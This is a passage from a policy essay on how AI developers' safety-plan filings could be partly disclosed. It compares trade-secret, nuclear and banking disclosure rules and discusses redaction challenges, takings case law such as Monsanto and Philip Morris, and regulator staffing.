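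A stricter rule would require the developer to give a reason for each deletion and show that this reason alone justified it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a related scheme for research papers, with four levels of disclosure meant to separate the evidence for a safety claim from details that would help someone misuse or copy a model.

Supervised access worked better for the opponents in the Catawba licensing case than it has in the EPA's little-used reading rooms. AI developers choose their own outside readers, both in the audits that Illinois will require and in METR's reviews. ARI proposes that each area of risk eventually have two private examiners, one of them assigned by the government. Developers would pay the examiners through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI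 concedes that no healthy market of such examiners exists yet, so government staff would do all the work at first.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, have a confidential panel check sensitive evidence and decide whether it needs protection. A paper could not rest its main result on evidence that was too sensitive even for the panel. The same rule would suit safety plans. A developer could keep some evidence from all outsiders, but it could not then cite that evidence to the public as proof that a model was safe.

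Finally, stored filings can remain at risk even after a programme lapses, as the 2024 intrusion into the chemical security system showed. California limits which officials may read its confidential AI summaries, but the filings would become much more attractive to attackers if they included full security plans. A regulator could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows auditors to do, and it has no need to store model weights. ARI wants security controls to match the sensitivity of each filing. Its proposed regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so the law should specify in advance what happens to the stored filings.

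### How to challenge a redaction

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Hattingh (2025) warned about the treatment of trade secrets in draft bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. All four bills let developers delete whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, and none had a procedure for contesting a deletion.

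A trade secret can be almost any information that a company keeps private and that is valuable because rivals don't have it. Hattingh's examples include knowledge of what does not work and the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. A valid claim could therefore cover something the public needs. If a developer invented a safety test so simple that any description would let rivals copy it, the developer could lawfully redact the entire test. A company could also make a doubtful claim to hide something embarrassing, knowing that nobody was likely to check.

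The Michigan and Illinois bills included outside auditors, but Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims. He proposed two changes. The first is a public-interest exception, under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The developer could still redact the information on other grounds, such as public safety. The exception would also do little about a plan that was vague from the start, because the developer would keep much of its freedom to decide what to write.

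The second change is a review by the state's attorney general. Chemical companies already face a fuller version of this under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, a 1986 law that requires them to report hazardous chemicals to state and local officials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade Secrecy Claims for Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Information* (1988) allows a company to withhold only a chemical's specific identity from these reports, and the company must give its general class instead.

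According to the EPA's *Instructions for Completing the EPCRA Trade Secret Substantiation Form* (2024), the company must justify its claim when it files the report, by answering six questions. It has to explain:

- how it protects the secret
- whether it has told anyone who is free to pass it on
- which government bodies it has told
- how it uses the chemical, and why rivals would want to know
- what substantial harm disclosure would do to its competitive position
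- how easily a rival could identify the chemical by analysing the product or waste

The two procedures compare as follows:

| Stage | Chemical right-to-know rule | Hattingh's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company sends the EPA full and public versions of its answers, signed by an owner, operator or senior official | The developer sends its redactions and reasons to the attorney general |
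| Who can start a review | The EPA, or any member of the public by petition | The attorney general, who may or must review the claim |
| First check | The EPA decides within 30 days of a petition whether the answers would justify secrecy if they were true | The attorney general compares the claim with the legal standard |
| Company's reply | 30 days to send more evidence, or to appeal if the answers were not good enough | A hearing, and a chance to suggest another way to inform the public |
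| Decision | Within nine months of the petition | No deadline |
| Appeal | The company can go to the EPA's general counsel and then to court, and the petitioner can go to court | Not specified |
| If the claim fails | The EPA gives notice and can then release the name | The developer's document comes out with the information restored |

Hattingh mentions that the federal chemical rules allow public petitions, but he leaves petitions out of his four steps. They would be worth adding, because an attorney general with many other duties might never start a review. A researcher who noticed that a developer had deleted its method for testing help with cyberattacks from the published plan could then ask the state to examine the claim of confidentiality. In the meantime, the published plan would at least give the type of test, just as a chemical report gives the class of chemical.

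The chemical procedure would need some changes. Nine months is too long, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. Rivals could also file petitions to annoy one another, so the state would need a quick way to dismiss weak ones. Deciding what an AI company may claim as a trade secret is also harder, because a chemical's name is one clearly defined fact, while an AI trade secret could be a dataset, a method or a failed experiment. Hattingh suggests that the law could list some items that always stay protected, such as model weights, and others that developers must always disclose.

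As enacted, SB 53 does not include Hattingh's exception or his review, and a reader cannot make the state investigate. Illinois's auditors will be able to read the redacted text, which addresses part of his criticism but not his doubts about the auditors.

### What happens when the government has promised secrecy

Hattingh thinks legislatures should add the exception early, because the US Constitution may make it expensive to add later. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property.

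Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides with the government. It sued over a law that let the EPA disclose some of the data and use it when considering other companies' applications. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality. Disclosure would not be a taking.
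- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed their confidentiality. Disclosing these data could be a taking.
- After that, the law openly allowed the disclosure of safety data. A company that still applied for a registration had accepted the terms, so disclosure would not be a taking.

The Court held that Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking, and that the lower court had been wrong to block the EPA. It did not strike down any part of the law, although Hattingh writes that it did. Under this ruling, the government can disclose information it once promised to keep secret, but it may have to pay the owner. If a training method is worth billions of dollars to an AI company, the compensation might be large enough to prevent disclosure in practice.

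A later First Circuit case, *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), went further, even though nobody had made the tobacco companies an explicit promise. It concerned a 1996 Massachusetts law that required the companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish a list if this "could reduce risks to public health". Two of the three judges ruled against the state, for different reasons.

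Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, found that the general protection of trade secrets gave the companies some reasonable expectation of secrecy, and that publication could destroy the trade secrets behind brands worth billions. He thought the state should have to show more than a possible health benefit before publishing them. He also rejected the argument that the companies had accepted the terms by choosing to sell in Massachusetts. Monsanto had received a registration and other legal advantages in exchange for its data, but he did not consider permission to sell a legal product a comparable benefit. According to Torruella, the judge who agreed with the result would have given companies even more protection, leaving little room to weigh the public interest.

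Torruella contrasted the Massachusetts law with two narrower ones that the tobacco companies had accepted. Minnesota made public which products contained certain harmful substances, such as arsenic and lead. Texas collected full ingredient lists but kept trade secrets confidential. Together these laws amount to tiered disclosure, and he saw no evidence that they would protect health less well than the Massachusetts law.

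Hattingh's exception would probably fare better in court than the Massachusetts law, because it covers only information *necessary* to inform the public. But a developer could use Torruella's argument about selling a legal product, since the state AI laws do not require a licence to release a model. Hattingh suggests offering companies a registration or some protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the federal government's restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026 as a "de facto" licensing scheme, but an informal restriction is unlikely to count as the kind of benefit Monsanto received.

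States have begun to promise developers confidentiality. California exempts their confidential summaries from its public-records law, which looks much like the guarantee Monsanto had from 1972 to 1978. If the state later decided to publish old summaries, developers could plausibly demand compensation. A legislature could avoid much of this risk by warning developers now that it may publish safety-critical parts of future filings. The warning would make some developers more guarded, but that would be a much smaller problem than having to compensate them for a broken promise.

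### Sorting eight items from an invented plan

The table sorts an invented developer's safety plan by the logic of the older rules. It treats model weights like nuclear material, test results like a chemical plant's worst-case estimates, and alignment methods (ways of training a model to follow its developer's intentions) like the identity of a chemical. Others might reasonably choose different comparisons. The chemical column combines the security, accident and right-to-know rules.

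| Item | Bank rules | Nuclear rules | Chemical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | General description | Public | Public |
| Test results | Confidential | Public, except details useful to an attacker | Reading room |
| Misuse filter details | Confidential | Secret | Secret |
| Security of model weights | General description of important systems | Secret | Secret |
| Conditions for pausing | General description | Public | Public |
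| Staffing | Principal officers public, the rest confidential | Safety staff public, guards secret | Emergency contacts public, security staff secret |
| Incident response | General description | Public, except how security forces would respond | Public, with more detail for emergency services |
| Alignment methods | Confidential | Public, unless the company has a valid trade-secret claim | Public, unless the company substantiates a trade-secret claim |

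All three sets of rules keep the details of misuse filters from the public. They differ most on test results. Suppose the plan reports that a model raised beginners' success at one step in making a dangerous virus from 10 percent to 30 percent, just under the company's threshold of 35 percent. Under the banking rules, the company could leave this near miss out of its public section, because weaknesses are not on the list of public topics. The nuclear rules would favour publishing the percentages but withholding the laboratory instructions. Under the chemical rules, a visitor could read the figures in a federal reading room and take notes.

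The results differ because the regulators use different criteria for what to withhold. Bank regulators decided what outsiders need to know to understand the company, and everything else stays confidential. The NRC asks whether a detail would help an attacker. Chemical regulators mostly look at which document contains the information, so a developer under their rules could hide its test results by moving them into the security plan. The bank rules are not the most secretive on every item, because a bank must describe its important information systems at least in general terms.

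I think nuclear rules would suit test results best, but some would need more care. A test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon might fall under federal secrecy law. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, explores how the Atomic Energy Act applies to AI and what that could mean for state regulation.

Developers who sort their safety information into public and confidential parts would also have to cover models they use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) divides the information about these models into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For each category, it weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure and considers how to reduce the risks. Sorting information this way is slower than declaring an entire document secret,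 but it would avoid much of the unnecessary secrecy of the US chemical security rules (CFATS).

### Is AI too different?

AI changes much faster than banking, where regulators can take up to twelve months to respond to a living will. A developer that released a new model every three months would release four models while waiting that long for a response.

But a regulator does not have to review a whole plan each time. ARI proposes quarterly reports, plus a filing within four business days of any material change in how far a developer has automated its research. Readers of the public documents also need to see what has changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and concluded that the revisions are systematically hard to follow. It notes that California and EU rules accept a snapshot of the revised document. Requiring developers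 to publish a marked comparison with the previous version would take them almost no effort.

The objection that nobody has an agreed test for an adequate AI safety plan is harder to answer. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, so ARI separates compliance from adequacy and would never let private examiners judge the latter. The government would set minimum standards, using evidence from developers, its own technical staff and independent researchers, and would raise those standards as the science improved. Mitch and colleagues leave the detailed security controls for AI undefined because the standards for such controls are still evolving.

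Bank regulators also started without a clear definition of a "credible" living will, but they found specific faults that banks could fix. AI regulators could likewise start with specific faults, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model. A finding that a plan has no known faults would be much weaker than a finding that it is adequate, and the regulator should say so when it publishes the verdict.

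Much of the secrecy in AI is also commercial, while nuclear secrecy is mostly meant to keep information from attackers. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep some information from rivals but a poor reason to keep it from a regulator. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case tried to give the public access to safety data without giving it to rivals. From 1978, qualified members of the public could request the data, but the EPA could not give it to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent. Such a rule would be hard to enforce today, since one reader could post the information online.

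ARI would require public summaries for only one of its four categories of research filing, safety, evaluation and oversight, because that category is less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. This division seems sensible for most subjects, but it works less well for AI that speeds up AI research, where the evidence could also help rivals, as Anthropic argued about METR's report. Officials and vetted readers would probably have to see more of that evidence than the public does.

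The shortage of qualified officials may be the most serious practical obstacle. The chemical security office and the FDIC had trouble staffing their reviews, and AI companies can pay experts far more than most governments. ARI suggests dedicated funding and special hiring powers, such as those of a national laboratory, as well as limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies.

Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that US officials were working on a plan to give Wall Street and Silicon Valley firms a larger role in jointly setting AI safety standards. The firms have the expertise, but they would also have an interest in setting standards they already met.

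The small number of leading developers makes the staffing problem easier. About 40,000 facilities sent information to the chemical security programme, while ARI's rules would cover only a handful of companies. In 2015 the Federal Reserve assigned 144 staff to the living wills of the 11 largest filers, or about 13 for each. At the same ratio, a regulator would need about 65 people for five AI developers. METR managed with far fewer at Anthropic, but the company cooperated and the subject was narrow. A regulator would have to cover many more subjects, including at companies that did not want it there.
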